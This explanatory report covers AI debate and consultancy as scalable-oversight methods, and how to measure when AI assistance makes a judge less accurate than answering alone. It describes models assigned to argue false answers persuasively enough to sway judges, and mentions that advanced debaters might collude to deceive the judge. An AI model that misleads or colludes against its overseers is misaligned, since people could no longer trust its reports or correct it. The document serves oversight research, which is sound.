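# When AI Assistance Makes Judges Less Accurate Than Answering Alone

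## How AI help can make a judge less accurate

Debate and consultancy use AI to help a judge check answers. Two AI systems argue about a question in debate, or one in consultancy, and the judge, who may be a person or another model, gives the final verdict. The judge is usually less capable than the systems that argue, and the arguments are meant to make up for this. But sometimes they lead a judge who had the right answer to give it up.

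In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, which it did. On the false side, the model argued that Washington funded exploratory research, found that commercial supersonic flight was not viable and sensibly moved on. It added, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This gives a reader who had picked the ban, perhaps from a vague memory of Concorde, a reason to doubt that answer. Across the ten topics in the experiment, 18 of the 80 people who dealt with a single AI advocate switched from the true statement to the false one.

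Models can also switch from a right verdict to a wrong one. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which a judging model looked at an image and called a wrong answer definitely incorrect, but called the same answer definitely correct when it came with a plausible explanation.

Judges need help because of a problem called scalable oversight, which is how to supervise an AI system that knows more than its supervisor. Developers train current models partly on human ratings of their outputs, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how well people can supervise them. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. There are others they can only recognise when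 done well, such as a backflip by a robot with awkward controls. In the hardest tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the rater to notice without help. The helper has to be about as capable as the system being supervised, which is why the paper proposes using a second AI. For example, a novice at the board game Go cannot tell whether a strong program's move is good, but can let two copies of the program play on from it and count the score at the end.

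The judge is often a model too, because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Its verdicts may then be used as training rewards, which makes its mistakes more harmful. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a judge who endorses a wrong answer teaches the model being trained that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

### Who argues and what the judge sees

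In debate, two AI systems receive a question with two candidate answers, and each defends one of them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran three-round debates. In each round, both debaters wrote at the same time, having seen only the arguments from earlier rounds. Each could think in a private scratchpad. The judge then read the question, the two answers and a transcript of the arguments (at most 900 words), and picked an answer.

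The details vary considerably between experiments. Some let the second speaker see what the first has just written, and some ask the judge for a confidence rating along with the answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges gave a probability for each answer and decided when to stop, losing a small part of their score for every further round. Elasky and colleagues changed the format more. In their version, one system proposes a solution, a critic that is not required to oppose it agrees or disagrees, and the judge marks the solution correct or incorrect.

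In consultancy, a single AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer. The judge sees both candidate answers, can usually question the consultant between rounds, and then chooses. In the standard test, the experimenters assign the consultant's answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge knows this can happen but not whether it has happened in the current session. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, reproduce a session in which questioning helped the judge correctly answer when a program first beat a professional at Go. The consultant had been assigned 1996 and cited a little-publicised victory. When the judge asked which program had beaten which player, the consultant gave a vaguer story about a 1990s program called Handtalk. The judge asked again for the player's name, and when the consultant didn't provide one, the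 judge chose 2016.

Michael and colleagues made consultancy this harsh to represent the worst case of RLHF, in which raters cannot tell true from false and training rewards whatever sounds true. The even split between right and wrong answers also gives the judge the same starting position as in debate.

In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it believes is right, as a system in actual use would more often do. Kenton and colleagues studied this without running new sessions, by keeping only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. The consultant was now right on 71 to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, so trusting it was usually a good policy. Its remaining errors were probably on the harder questions, where a weaker judge is least likely to catch them.

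Many of these experiments also have an information asymmetry, in which the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot. The source is typically a science-fiction story from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with long texts. Debaters may quote from the story, and software marks word-for-word matches so the judge knows which quotations to trust. In the debates of Michael and colleagues, one round could reveal on average at most 1.8% of a story. Without the asymmetry, everyone sees the same material, and the debaters' only advantage is that they are better at the task.

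### The premise behind debate

Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, a debater who lies will tend to lose, and two debaters who want to win will both do best by telling the truth.

In one example, two debaters argue over where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge knew neither fact and did not have to weigh every consideration about both places, because each debater picked the strongest reply available and one line of argument was enough. In an idealised version with perfect play on both sides, a judge who can only do quick computations (polynomial time) could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class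 of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. By checking a single system's answer, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify.

The theory does not imply that a particular judge will do better on a particular question. Irving and colleagues say that whether their claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. The theory concerns debaters trained to near-perfect play, and Kenton and colleagues note that its guarantees hold only once that training has converged. Their own experiments, like those of Khan and colleagues, prompted existing models to debate. The original framework also required the honest debater to have unrealistic computing power, enough to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that reduce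 this to a polynomial number. The debaters must also actually oppose each other, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists as a limitation that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge.

A debate can also mislead the judge by ending too early. In the holiday example, the judge leans towards Bali, then Alaska, then Bali again, and would have been wrong if the debate had ended with the passport objection. Irving and colleagues therefore want a debate to continue until a debater sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than stop when the judge feels ready to decide. A three-round debate with a word limit stops after three rounds, even if another argument would change the judge's mind.

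The logic also has a gap that better debaters would not close by themselves. The premise compares the two debaters with each other and leaves out how accurate the judge would be alone. When there are two answers and one is true, the share of debates that the truthful side wins is the judge's accuracy. If that share is 80%, a judge who would otherwise have guessed improves from 50% to 80%, but one who would have scored 90% alone gets worse. Kenton and colleagues observed such a loss on text tasks with nothing hidden, using Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge. Debaters were more persuasive when they held the correct answer, yet the judge did worse after debate than when it answered directly.

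### What an average can hide

Most of the early tests could hardly have detected such a loss. Michael and colleagues chose fictional stories so that judges could not draw on what they already knew, and in 91% of their debates the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55% for either answer. This suited their aim of testing whether debate can carry knowledge from experts to someone who lacks it. But a judge who starts out guessing has almost no knowledge to be talked out of, even though half of the initial guesses will be right by luck. The encouraging results from these tests therefore do not carry over to questions that the judge can often answer unaided, because a judge who gets 90 out of 100 right alone can gain at most ten correct answers and can lose as many as ninety.

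Even when judges have accuracy to lose, gains and losses can cancel out. In the consultancy sessions of Carro and colleagues, 18 people moved away from the true statement and 16 moved to it. Accuracy only went from 51.25% to 48.75%, although 34 of 80 people had changed their answer. Among the model judges of Cai and colleagues, plausible explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by more than twelve percentage points, but overall accuracy fell by less than two because the judges also became more likely to accept right answers. Counting gains and losses separately reveals both effects, which an operator who looks only at total accuracy would miss.

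### Compared with what?

A score for assisted judges means little without a reference point, and the literature uses several. In Khan and colleagues' study, model judges assisted by debate were about 76% accurate, which was 22 points above consultancy, 28 points above judges with no help and 17 points below judges who had read the whole story. Each comparison supports a different conclusion about how well debate works.

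Comparing debate with consultancy isolates the effect of adding an opponent. This common comparison favors debate because the assigned consultant defends a false answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason, and Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy instead. More importantly, a judge can be more accurate with debate than with consultancy but less accurate with either than with no help.

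Harm is visible only when assisted judges are compared with the same judges, or comparable ones, answering alone. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an experiment with human judges on claims about COVID-19, reports final accuracies of 70.1% for debate and 60.0% for consultancy. Relative to the judges' starting accuracy, debate raised accuracy by about seven points and consultancy lowered it by a little over one.

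The score of judges with full information provides a ceiling, and the distance to it indicates how much of the hidden source's value the arguments failed to convey. In the hidden-text experiments, unassisted judges are handicapped because the experimenters withheld the text. Beating such a judge may show mainly that the debaters passed on useful quotations, which is how Elasky and colleagues read part of the earlier gains. Where nothing is hidden, the judge working alone already has full information, so the unassisted and full-information scores are the same. Debate then has to improve the judge's reasoning, which is harder than supplying missing facts.

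### The order of work

Anyone running a protocol should first measure how accurately the judge answers the same questions alone, before seeing any arguments. They should then separate the results by whether the judge already knew the answer, because a single total combines the errors that assistance corrected with those it caused. If assistance caused errors, the operator should find out why before changing anything. The judge may have been persuaded by a wrong argument or may have lost track of a long transcript, and these problems need different remedies. The operator should then protect the judge, for example with different instructions, and measure again, since a judge who resists every argument will also resist the correct ones. Finally, some questions are better left to the judge alone, and the operator needs the earlier measurements to identify them.

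## Finding out what the judge would have answered alone

An operator can learn what a judge would have answered without help in two ways. One is to have separate people, or a separate run of the same model, answer the questions alone. The other is to ask each judge for an answer before and after the arguments.

### Separate judges or the same judge twice

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's unaided accuracy in separate runs. They gave the judging model 128 questions from each of nine tasks, each with two candidate answers and nothing else, and compared its accuracy with the same model's accuracy after debate and consultancy. This works well for models because nothing carries over from one run to the next, so the operator can ask the same model the same question with and without help and see which answers differ.

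People remember questions they have already answered, so a separate baseline needs different people. Comparing two groups can show that one scored higher, but not whether any one person gave up a right answer, so it can't give a loss rate. The groups may also differ by chance. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the people who were about to read a debate got 41.3% right beforehand, while those about to question a consultant got 51.25% on questions from the same ten topics. The debate group finished at 57.6%, which is about 16 points higher than its own first score but only about six points higher than the consultant group's.

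Asking the same person twice avoids both problems, but the first answer may influence the second. Judges may want to stick to an answer they have just given, which would make both the loss rate and the gain rate too low. To check for this, the operator can have some judges read the arguments without recording a first answer. If these judges are about as accurate as the others, recording a first answer probably had little effect.

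When the judge is a model, the influence can come from the prompt. In their published debate prompt, Carro and colleagues repeat the judge's first answer, tell the judge to take that answer into account, and forbid the judge to rely on general knowledge. The prompt for the first answer does not include this ban. The consultancy prompt includes it but does not repeat the first answer. If judges without an assigned belief also received the debate prompt's wording, some of the fall in their accuracy may come from the instructions rather than the arguments. The prompts for answering alone and with assistance should differ only in the transcript.

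### What each control isolates

A judge's accuracy when answering directly is the baseline for measuring harm from assistance, provided the judge does the same task with and without help. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the unassisted judge has to solve the problem, while the assisted judge only marks someone else's solution correct or incorrect. Gemini 3 Flash, one of their judges, solved 12.5% of the abstract grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. A coin toss would mark about half of the proposed solutions correctly, so comparing the judge's solving score with its marking score would make almost any help look good.

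If the debaters can see a source that the judge can't, a second control gives the judge both the question and the source. In tests by Kenton and colleagues, every judging model, even the weakest, did best this way. An operator who can give the judge the source should therefore compare debate with doing that.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) objects that an unassisted judge is a weak baseline, because any help from a stronger model gives the judge some extra information or intelligence, and nobody knows how to adjust for the amount. This is a good objection when the aim is to rank protocols, but it matters less when the aim is to detect harm, since assistance has plainly done harm if the judge does worse despite the extra information or intelligence.

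The answer-only condition separates the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its arguments. A judge may change an answer merely because a capable system gave a different one. The difference between direct answering and answer-only measures this effect, and the difference between answer-only and the full transcript measures what the arguments add. Elasky and colleagues use answer-only as their simplest baseline, showing the judge the problem and the proposed solution with no defence of it. They also keep the proposed solutions the same across conditions, so differences in scores cannot come from the AI producing a better solution in one of them.

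This control adds nothing in a two-option debate, because a judge answering alone already sees both answers, and in the debate each answer has a defender. In consultancy, the judge also learns which answer the AI supports. If the experimenters picked that answer by coin toss, the recommendation alone carries no information about which answer is correct, and a judge who follows it is making a mistake. If the AI picked the answer, following its recommendation may be sensible.

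The last control is to ask judges the same question twice with no help in between. Judges change some answers for reasons unrelated to the arguments, and some right first answers are lucky guesses that they won't repeat. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, there were 135 consultancy sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for it, yet in 14 of them the judge ended up wrong. Some of these judges may have had second thoughts and others may have distrusted the consultant, so this is only a rough estimate of what asking again would do. When the consultant argued against a right answer, judges gave it up in 71 of 140 sessions. Without an ask-twice group, we can't tell how many of the 71 would have changed anyway. Carro and colleagues ran five groups of human judges but did not include an ask-twice group.

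### Extra checks for model judges

One right answer to a two-option question is weak evidence that a model can answer it reliably. Repeated sampling gives better evidence. For example, the operator might ask the question in ten separate runs and count it as known if at least nine answers are right. A model that guessed at random in each run would pass about 1% of the time (11 in 1,024).

Models do not guess afresh each time they are asked a question. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled judging models repeatedly and measured the correlation between each model's errors, where 0 means that the samples err independently and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. On one benchmark the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. A model with no knowledge but a fixed leaning would be right ten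 times out of ten on half of such questions. A stable answer across repeated samples is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that the model knows it. Changing the wording and layout between samples removes some of the accidental stability.

The sampling settings also matter. Carro and colleagues ran their proprietary judges at temperature 0, where a model mostly repeats itself, while Yang and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.7 for repeated samples. The operator should also use one batch of samples to pick the known questions and a new batch to measure the baseline. Otherwise, questions the judge got right by luck will inflate the baseline, and accuracy will seem to fall even if the arguments have no effect.

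A judge's verdict may stay the same only because the answers stay in the same order. MiniMax-M2.7, among the better judges tested by Yang and colleagues, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. The effect can be much larger after a debate. Carro and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that was 74.4% accurate before the debate, scored 83.3% when the argument for the truth came first and 42.4% when it came second. If they had tested only one order, they would have concluded either that debate helped this judge or that it severely reduced its accuracy, depending on which order they used.

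Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in mean accuracy between using both answer orders and randomising the order, and they consider randomising enough. That is reasonable for an average over many questions, but a judge should be counted as knowing the answer to a particular question only if it is right in both orders. The order must also stay the same before and after help, or a change caused by position will count as a correct answer lost after help.

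Memorised questions are harder to deal with. A model that saw a benchmark item in training may answer it well alone, but it will not have that advantage on the operator's own questions. Carro and colleagues think the facts behind their statements were probably in the training data, and Claude Sonnet 4 got about 85% right before reading anything. Assistance can correct few of such a judge's answers and could spoil many. But the judge may also be less willing to give up a memorised answer than one it worked out, so it is unclear whether memorisation biases the loss rate up or down. Newly written questions are the best remedy. Where the debaters have a text hidden from the judge, memorisation is also simple to check for, because the judge alone should score close to chance. If it scores much higher, it either remembers the text or can guess from the options.

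Software can also record a change of verdict that the judge never made. In Yang and colleagues' debate runs, the program recorded answer A whenever it could not parse a first-round verdict, and in later rounds it kept the previous verdict instead. Accuracy rose by up to 32 points between the first round and the last, but Yang and colleagues had not saved the raw outputs and could not say how much of the rise came from the debate.

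### Extra checks for human judges

An operator cannot usefully ask a person the same question ten times, so confidence ratings have to replace repeated sampling. Carro and colleagues collected a rating from 0 to 100 with every answer, as did *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. A right answer given with a confidence of 10 is probably a guess, and losing it is weaker evidence about the protocol than losing one held at 90. Ratings also show when assistance lowers a judge's confidence in a right answer, say from 90 to 55, without changing the answer.

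The meaning of a confidence rating depends on the scale. A 50 means even odds when judges give probabilities, as Michael and colleagues asked them to, but not on the scale Carro and colleagues used, where 0 meant "not at all confident". Judges can also be too confident, as those in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* were after both protocols, especially when their confidence exceeded 80. Before assuming that judges know the answers they first gave confidently, the operator should check that those answers are right more often than the others.

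No person should judge the same question in two conditions. Someone who has read a debate can no longer answer the question as if they hadn't, and will still have its arguments in mind during a consultancy on the same question. To compare protocols, the operator can give each person different questions under each protocol and rotate the questions between people.

This still leaves some carry-over if the questions are related. The 68 participants in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* each judged several claims about COVID-19, so what they learned in one session could affect the next. Carro and colleagues allowed one session per person, which rules out carry-over but takes many more people. They recruited about 690 and kept 507, after removing those who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast and, where necessary, removing others at random to balance the groups.

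### Testing the changed answers

With two answers per question, the operator can sort the questions into four groups. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

| | Right after help | Wrong after help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Wrong alone | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 61 | 39 | 100 |

Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. With help, 12 of the 100 answers changed for the worse and 3 for the better. McNemar's test uses only these 15 questions, because the other 85 give no evidence about the direction of change. If help had no net effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would be 2 × 576/32,768, or about 0.035.

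If the 70% and the 61% had come from two separate groups of 100 answers, a standard comparison of proportions would give a p-value of about 0.18, and the nine-point fall could easily be chance. Pairing does not always lower the p-value this much. With 25 losses and 16 gains, accuracy also falls by nine points, but McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.21 because the judge changes many answers in both directions.

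Carro and colleagues collected 192 judgments from Claude Sonnet 4 before and after consultancy. The model switched from right to wrong on about 22 and from wrong to right on about 7. An exact test on these counts gives a p-value of roughly 0.008, and they report 0.041 after correcting for multiple tests.

The test cannot detect losses when gains offset them, as with the 18 losses and 16 gains among their human judges in consultancy. The four counts are therefore more informative than the p-value.

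McNemar's test also assumes that pairs are independent, which isn't true if one person answers several questions. Carro and colleagues had a similar problem with people who deliberated in the same room. They computed the net change for each room, then repeatedly flipped the signs at random to see how often chance alone produced a total as large as the real one. An operator can do the same with the net change for each person.

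A high p-value may only mean that the study was too small to detect an effect. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from debate for two of their five pairs of models, and calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.3 points in one pair and 4.6 in the other. They conclude that debate brought no gain larger than about three to five points, which is a weaker claim than that it had no effect. Anyone claiming that assistance did not make judges less accurate needs to do the same calculation.

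### When the consultant must be wrong half the time

In the standard test of consultancy, the experimenters decide how often the consultant argues for the false answer, and the judges' overall accuracy depends heavily on that choice. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges gave the right final answer in 183 of 218 cases (84%) when the consultant argued for the truth and in 86 of 230 (37%) when it argued for the false answer. With about equal numbers of each, overall accuracy was 60%, slightly below the judges' initial accuracy.

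Suppose instead that the consultant is right on 84% of questions, as the model used by Kenton and colleagues was on text questions with nothing hidden, and that judges react as before, answering correctly 84% of the time when the consultant is right and 37% when it is wrong. Their accuracy would be 0.84 × 84% + 0.16 × 37%, or about 76%, which is 15 points above their starting accuracy. A consultant that was right on about 52% of questions would have been enough for them to match their starting accuracy. So debate beating assigned consultancy does not show that consultancy harms judges in ordinary use.

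However, the 76% is probably too optimistic. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were worse at catching a wrong consultant when it had chosen its own answer than when the experimenters had assigned one, so the 37% would be lower.

Open consultancy can also reward a judge who does no checking. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge who believes whatever the AI chooses to argue. With a mostly truthful model, this judge would score better than one who tried to check, despite providing no oversight. Their example model chose the right side in over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems. A good average in open consultancy may therefore reflect how honest today's models are, and it would fall if a model had reason to mislead.

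They propose to measure the AI's incentive instead. Their agent score difference is log *p*(true) − log *p*(false), where *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the AI argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the AI argues for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29, so an AI rewarded for being believed does better by telling the truth. This measure requires no assumption about how often the AI is right, but it cannot replace the unassisted baseline. In this example, a judge who would have given the true answer with probability 0.9 alone drops to 0.8 after the honest argument and 0.4 after the dishonest one. The simplest way to detect harm is to publish accuracy separately for right and wrong consultants, so that readers can weight the two by how often they expect the AI to be right in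 use.

### What a report has to publish

Yang and colleagues list what any study with a model as judge should disclose, including answer-order tests, unreadable outputs and paired statistics. A claim that help made a judge less accurate needs some of the same items and several more:

- the four counts of right and wrong answers before and after help, for each protocol, with the number of questions and of judges behind them
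- whether the baseline came from separate judges or the same ones, and the full wording of both prompts, including whether the judge saw its first answer again
- how many answers changed when judges answered twice with no help
- accuracy in the answer-only condition, wherever the AI recommends an answer
- who chose the answer the AI argued for, how often it was right, and the judge's accuracy in each case
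- for models, the temperature, the number of samples, the rule for calling a question known, and results for both answer orders
- for people, confidence before and after, and how many questions each person judged
- every excluded question or participant, and what the software recorded when it could not read a verdict
- the paired test, any correction for multiple tests, and the smallest loss the study could have detected

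## Separating gains on unknown questions from losses on known ones

The four counts of right and wrong answers before and after help give a loss rate and a gain rate. In the invented example of 100 questions, the judge got 70 right alone but got 12 of those wrong with help, a loss rate of 17.1%. It got 30 wrong alone and corrected 3 of those with help, a gain rate of 10%. These two rates and the unassisted accuracy determine how much accuracy rises or falls.

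### The formulas

Let *p* be the unassisted accuracy, *l* the loss rate and *g* the gain rate. After help, the judge is still right on a share *p*(1 − *l*) of all questions and newly right on a share (1 − *p*)*g*, so

assisted accuracy = *p*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *p*)*g*

Subtracting *p* gives

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*

Gains and losses cancel when (1 − *p*)*g* equals *pl*. Solving for *p* gives

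break-even accuracy = *g*/(*g* + *l*)

In the example, the break-even accuracy is 0.10/0.271, or about 37%. The judge was 70% accurate alone, far above that, and lost nine points.

The change in accuracy also equals (*g* + *l*) × (break-even accuracy − *p*). The break-even accuracy depends only on the ratio of *g* to *l*, while the size of the change also depends on their sum. Two protocols can therefore have the same break-even accuracy even if one changes far more answers.

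Researchers studying other kinds of AI help use the same formula with different names for its terms. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls the gain rate the correction rate and the loss rate the corruption rate. *HalluPrism* (2026) calls them the fix rate and the break rate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, use a critique score, which is *g*, and a confidence level, which is 1 − *l*. The formula follows from counting answers, so it holds for any judge and any set of questions with paired answers.

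Losses matter more when the judge is more accurate alone. Reitich points out that help raises accuracy only if the gain rate is more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times the loss rate, where *p* is the judge's accuracy alone. This multiplier is 3 for a judge who is 75% accurate alone and 19 for one who is 95% accurate. If the 95% judge loses more than one in 19 right answers, accuracy falls even if help corrects every error. For a judge who is 85% accurate alone, lowering the loss rate by one percentage point adds 0.85 points of accuracy, while raising the gain rate by one point adds only 0.15.

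This makes it risky to compare judges by their net change. Yang, Zhang and colleagues asked models school mathematics problems, then asked each model the same questions again. Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Yet GPT-4 Turbo gave up only 3.2% of its right answers, compared with 8.3% for Llama. GPT-4 Turbo lost accuracy because it started above its break-even accuracy of about 88%, while Llama gained because it started below its break-even accuracy of about 84%.

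### Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge

Carro and colleagues report enough to calculate the loss and gain rates for Claude Sonnet 4, judging alone and with no assigned beliefs. In consultancy, its accuracy fell from 84.38% to 76.56%. Of all 192 judgments, 11.46% went from right to wrong and 3.65% went from wrong to right. Dividing the first figure by the 84.38% it got right alone gives a loss rate of about 13.6%, and dividing the second by the 15.62% it got wrong alone gives a gain rate of about 23%.

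In debate, accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, with 8.95% of judgments going from right to wrong and 2.63% from wrong to right. The table works back from the percentages to the counts:

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 192 | 190 |
| Right alone | 162 | 162 |
| Right alone, wrong after help | 22 | 17 |
| Wrong alone | 30 | 28 |
| Wrong alone, right after help | 7 | 5 |
| Loss rate | 13.6% | 10.5% |
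| Gain rate | 23.3% | 17.9% |
| Break-even accuracy | 63% | 63% |
| Change in accuracy | −7.8 points | −6.3 points |

The gain rate was higher than the loss rate under both protocols, but accuracy still fell because Claude started with more than five times as many right answers as wrong ones. It would have had to correct 22 of its 30 wrong answers to keep its accuracy from falling in consultancy.

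The break-even accuracy and the ratio of gains to losses are almost the same for both protocols. Debate did slightly less damage because the judge changed fewer answers in both directions. But a difference of five losses out of 162 is too small to rank the protocols, and Carro and colleagues found no significant difference in final accuracy between them.

The 63% figure is rough because the gain rates rest on only 30 and 28 wrong answers. An approximate 95% interval for the break-even accuracy runs from 45% to 79% for consultancy and from 41% to 81% for debate. Even these intervals may be too narrow. The dataset has only 100 pairs of statements, and each appears about twice per protocol, so the 30 wrong answers may come from about 15 different questions. An accurate judge gives few wrong answers, so getting a usable estimate of the gain rate takes many more questions than estimating the loss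 rate alone.

Without the paired counts, the rates would be much less certain. In a published test that Reitich cites, GPT-4 reviewed its own answers and its score fell from 191 out of 200 to 183. It lost between 8 and 17 right answers, depending on how many of its nine errors it corrected. If Carro and colleagues had published only the accuracies for consultancy, readers could have worked out only that Claude's loss rate was between 9% and 28%.

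### Opposite movements behind a flat average

In another set of runs, Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a background belief about each topic in its system prompt. The belief was true in half of the runs and false in the other half. For example, the judge might be told that supersonic passenger aircraft had existed, or that they never had. Averaged over both halves, accuracy went from 52.27% to 50.75% in debate and from 51.5% to 48% in consultancy, and neither change was significant. But the two halves moved in opposite directions:

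| Protocol | Background belief | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after help | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 91.41% | 93.43% | 8 of 181 | 12 of 17 |
| Debate | False | 13.13% | 8.08% | 23 of 26 | 13 of 172 |
| Consultancy | True | 92% | 75% | 41 of 184 | 7 of 16 |
| Consultancy | False | 11% | 21% | 16 of 22 | 36 of 178 |

Debate moved the judge further towards the belief in its prompt, whether that belief was true or false. With a true belief, the judge lost only 4% of its right answers. Most of the losses came from the 26 right answers that conflicted with a false belief, of which the judge gave up 23.

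Consultancy moved both groups' accuracy towards 50%, as one would expect if judges often deferred to a consultant who is right half the time. Carro and colleagues interpret the result this way. Such deference leads well-informed judges to abandon many right answers and corrects some of the misinformed judges' errors.

The evidence is weaker for the debate pattern than for the consultancy pattern. Neither debate group changed significantly by itself, while both consultancy groups did. But the debate pattern recurred when the judge read a debate about one pair of statements and then answered a question about another pair on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 88.89% to 96.46% with true beliefs and fell from 14.65% to 5.56% with false ones. These runs do not give a loss rate, because the judge answered different questions before and after the debate.

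Differences between the prompts could explain part of the contrast. Only the debate prompt repeated the judge's first answer, which may be why the judge changed 14% of its answers in debate and 25% in consultancy. The direction of the changes is harder to explain this way, because the judge with a false belief abandoned nearly all of its right answers even though the prompt had just repeated them. The arguments may also have contributed, because Carro and colleagues required each debater to reason from the general belief that matched its statement. This made it easy to see from the transcript which statement fitted the belief in the judge's prompt.

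Combining the groups also produces misleading rates. The combined loss rate in debate is 15%, but the judge lost 4% of its right answers when it held a true belief and 88% when it held a false one. Average confidence fell in all four groups, including the two that became more accurate, so it does not reveal the difference between groups either. An operator should therefore calculate the rates separately for groups of questions likely to differ, such as topics on which the judge is known to hold a common misconception.

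### Lucky guesses

The loss rate counts every answer that was right at first, including lucky guesses. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 60 of 100 two-choice questions and guesses the other 40. The judge will get about 80 right, including about 20 lucky guesses. If the judge answers again, keeping the known answers and guessing afresh on the rest, about 10 of the 20 lucky guesses will turn wrong and about 10 of the 20 unlucky ones will turn right. Accuracy stays at about 80%, but the apparent loss rate is 10/80, or 12.5%, and the apparent gain rate is 10/20, or 50%, even though nobody persuaded the judge to change any answers.

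This apparent loss rate is about the size of those measured for Claude Sonnet 4, but guessing again does not explain Claude's fall in accuracy. If Claude had known some answers and guessed the rest, an accuracy of 84.38% would imply that it guessed on about 60 of the 192 consultancy questions. Guessing again on those 60 would have produced about 15 losses and 15 gains, whereas Claude had 22 losses and 7 gains. Some of the 22 losses may still have nothing to do with the consultant.

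In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how often verdicts change without any help. Two OpenAI models chose the better of two responses 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the task. With the temperature at 0, as in Carro and colleagues' tests of Claude, the figure was still 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. At the normal temperature, more than a quarter of the tasks had rates above 20%, while a similar number had no variation. Because instability differs so much between tasks, an operator should measure it on the same questions that get the protocol.

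Asking a question again within the same conversation can have a larger effect, perhaps because the repetition suggests that the first answer was wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues repeated questions without arguing for any answer and found loss rates between 0.1% and 24.3% across 11 models and three datasets. GPT-4 Turbo's loss rate was 3.2% on mathematics and about 12% on each of the other two datasets.

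To correct for this, the operator has the judge answer twice without help, calculates the loss and gain rates between those two answers, and subtracts them from the rates measured with help. For a model, the second answer should come from a fresh run. Suppose the judge in the example reads a debate, changes 9 of the 60 known answers to wrong ones, and guesses afresh on the other 40 questions. The judge then loses those 9 answers and 10 correct guesses, or 19 of the 80 right answers, for a loss rate of 23.75%. Subtracting the 12.5% loss rate without help leaves 11.25%, which is the 9 known answers as a share of the 80 that were right.

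The operator should subtract the losses and gains that occur without help separately, because they don't always cancel out. In *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025), students answered an identical question twice on the same page of a physics test, with three questions in between. About 4% of answers went from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by about two percentage points with no intervention.

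Subtraction can still underestimate the loss. Suppose the debate makes the judge lose the same 9 known answers but raises its accuracy on the guessed questions from 50% to 70%. Only 6 of the 20 lucky guesses then become wrong, for a total of 15 losses out of 80. Subtracting the expected 10 leaves 5, but the judge lost 9 known answers. The net change is still correct, but the subtraction understates both the harm and the benefit. For model judges, the operator can avoid this by first using repeated samples to identify the known questions, then counting losses only on those. The result is 9 out of 60, or 15%, whatever happens on the other questions.

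Running a separate control is often too expensive, but an operator who tests several protocols may already have the data for one. Carro and colleagues used the same prompt to get Claude's first answer before debate and before consultancy, on the same 100 pairs of statements. If Claude generated a new answer each time, comparing the two sets of first answers would show how often its answer changes without help.

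Education researchers have long had the same problem with tests taken before and after a course. *Adjusting for guessing and applying a statistical test* (Smith and Wagner, 2018) adjusts the counts of apparent learning and unlearning for guessing, and offers a way to check whether a difference is real or noise. Some other methods from this field are unsuitable here. *Guessing and Forgetting* (Cor and Sood, 2016) bases its correction on the assumption that people do not lose knowledge over short periods. That is reasonable for a course, but it would rule out the losses an operator is trying to measure.

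### Using the rates on other questions

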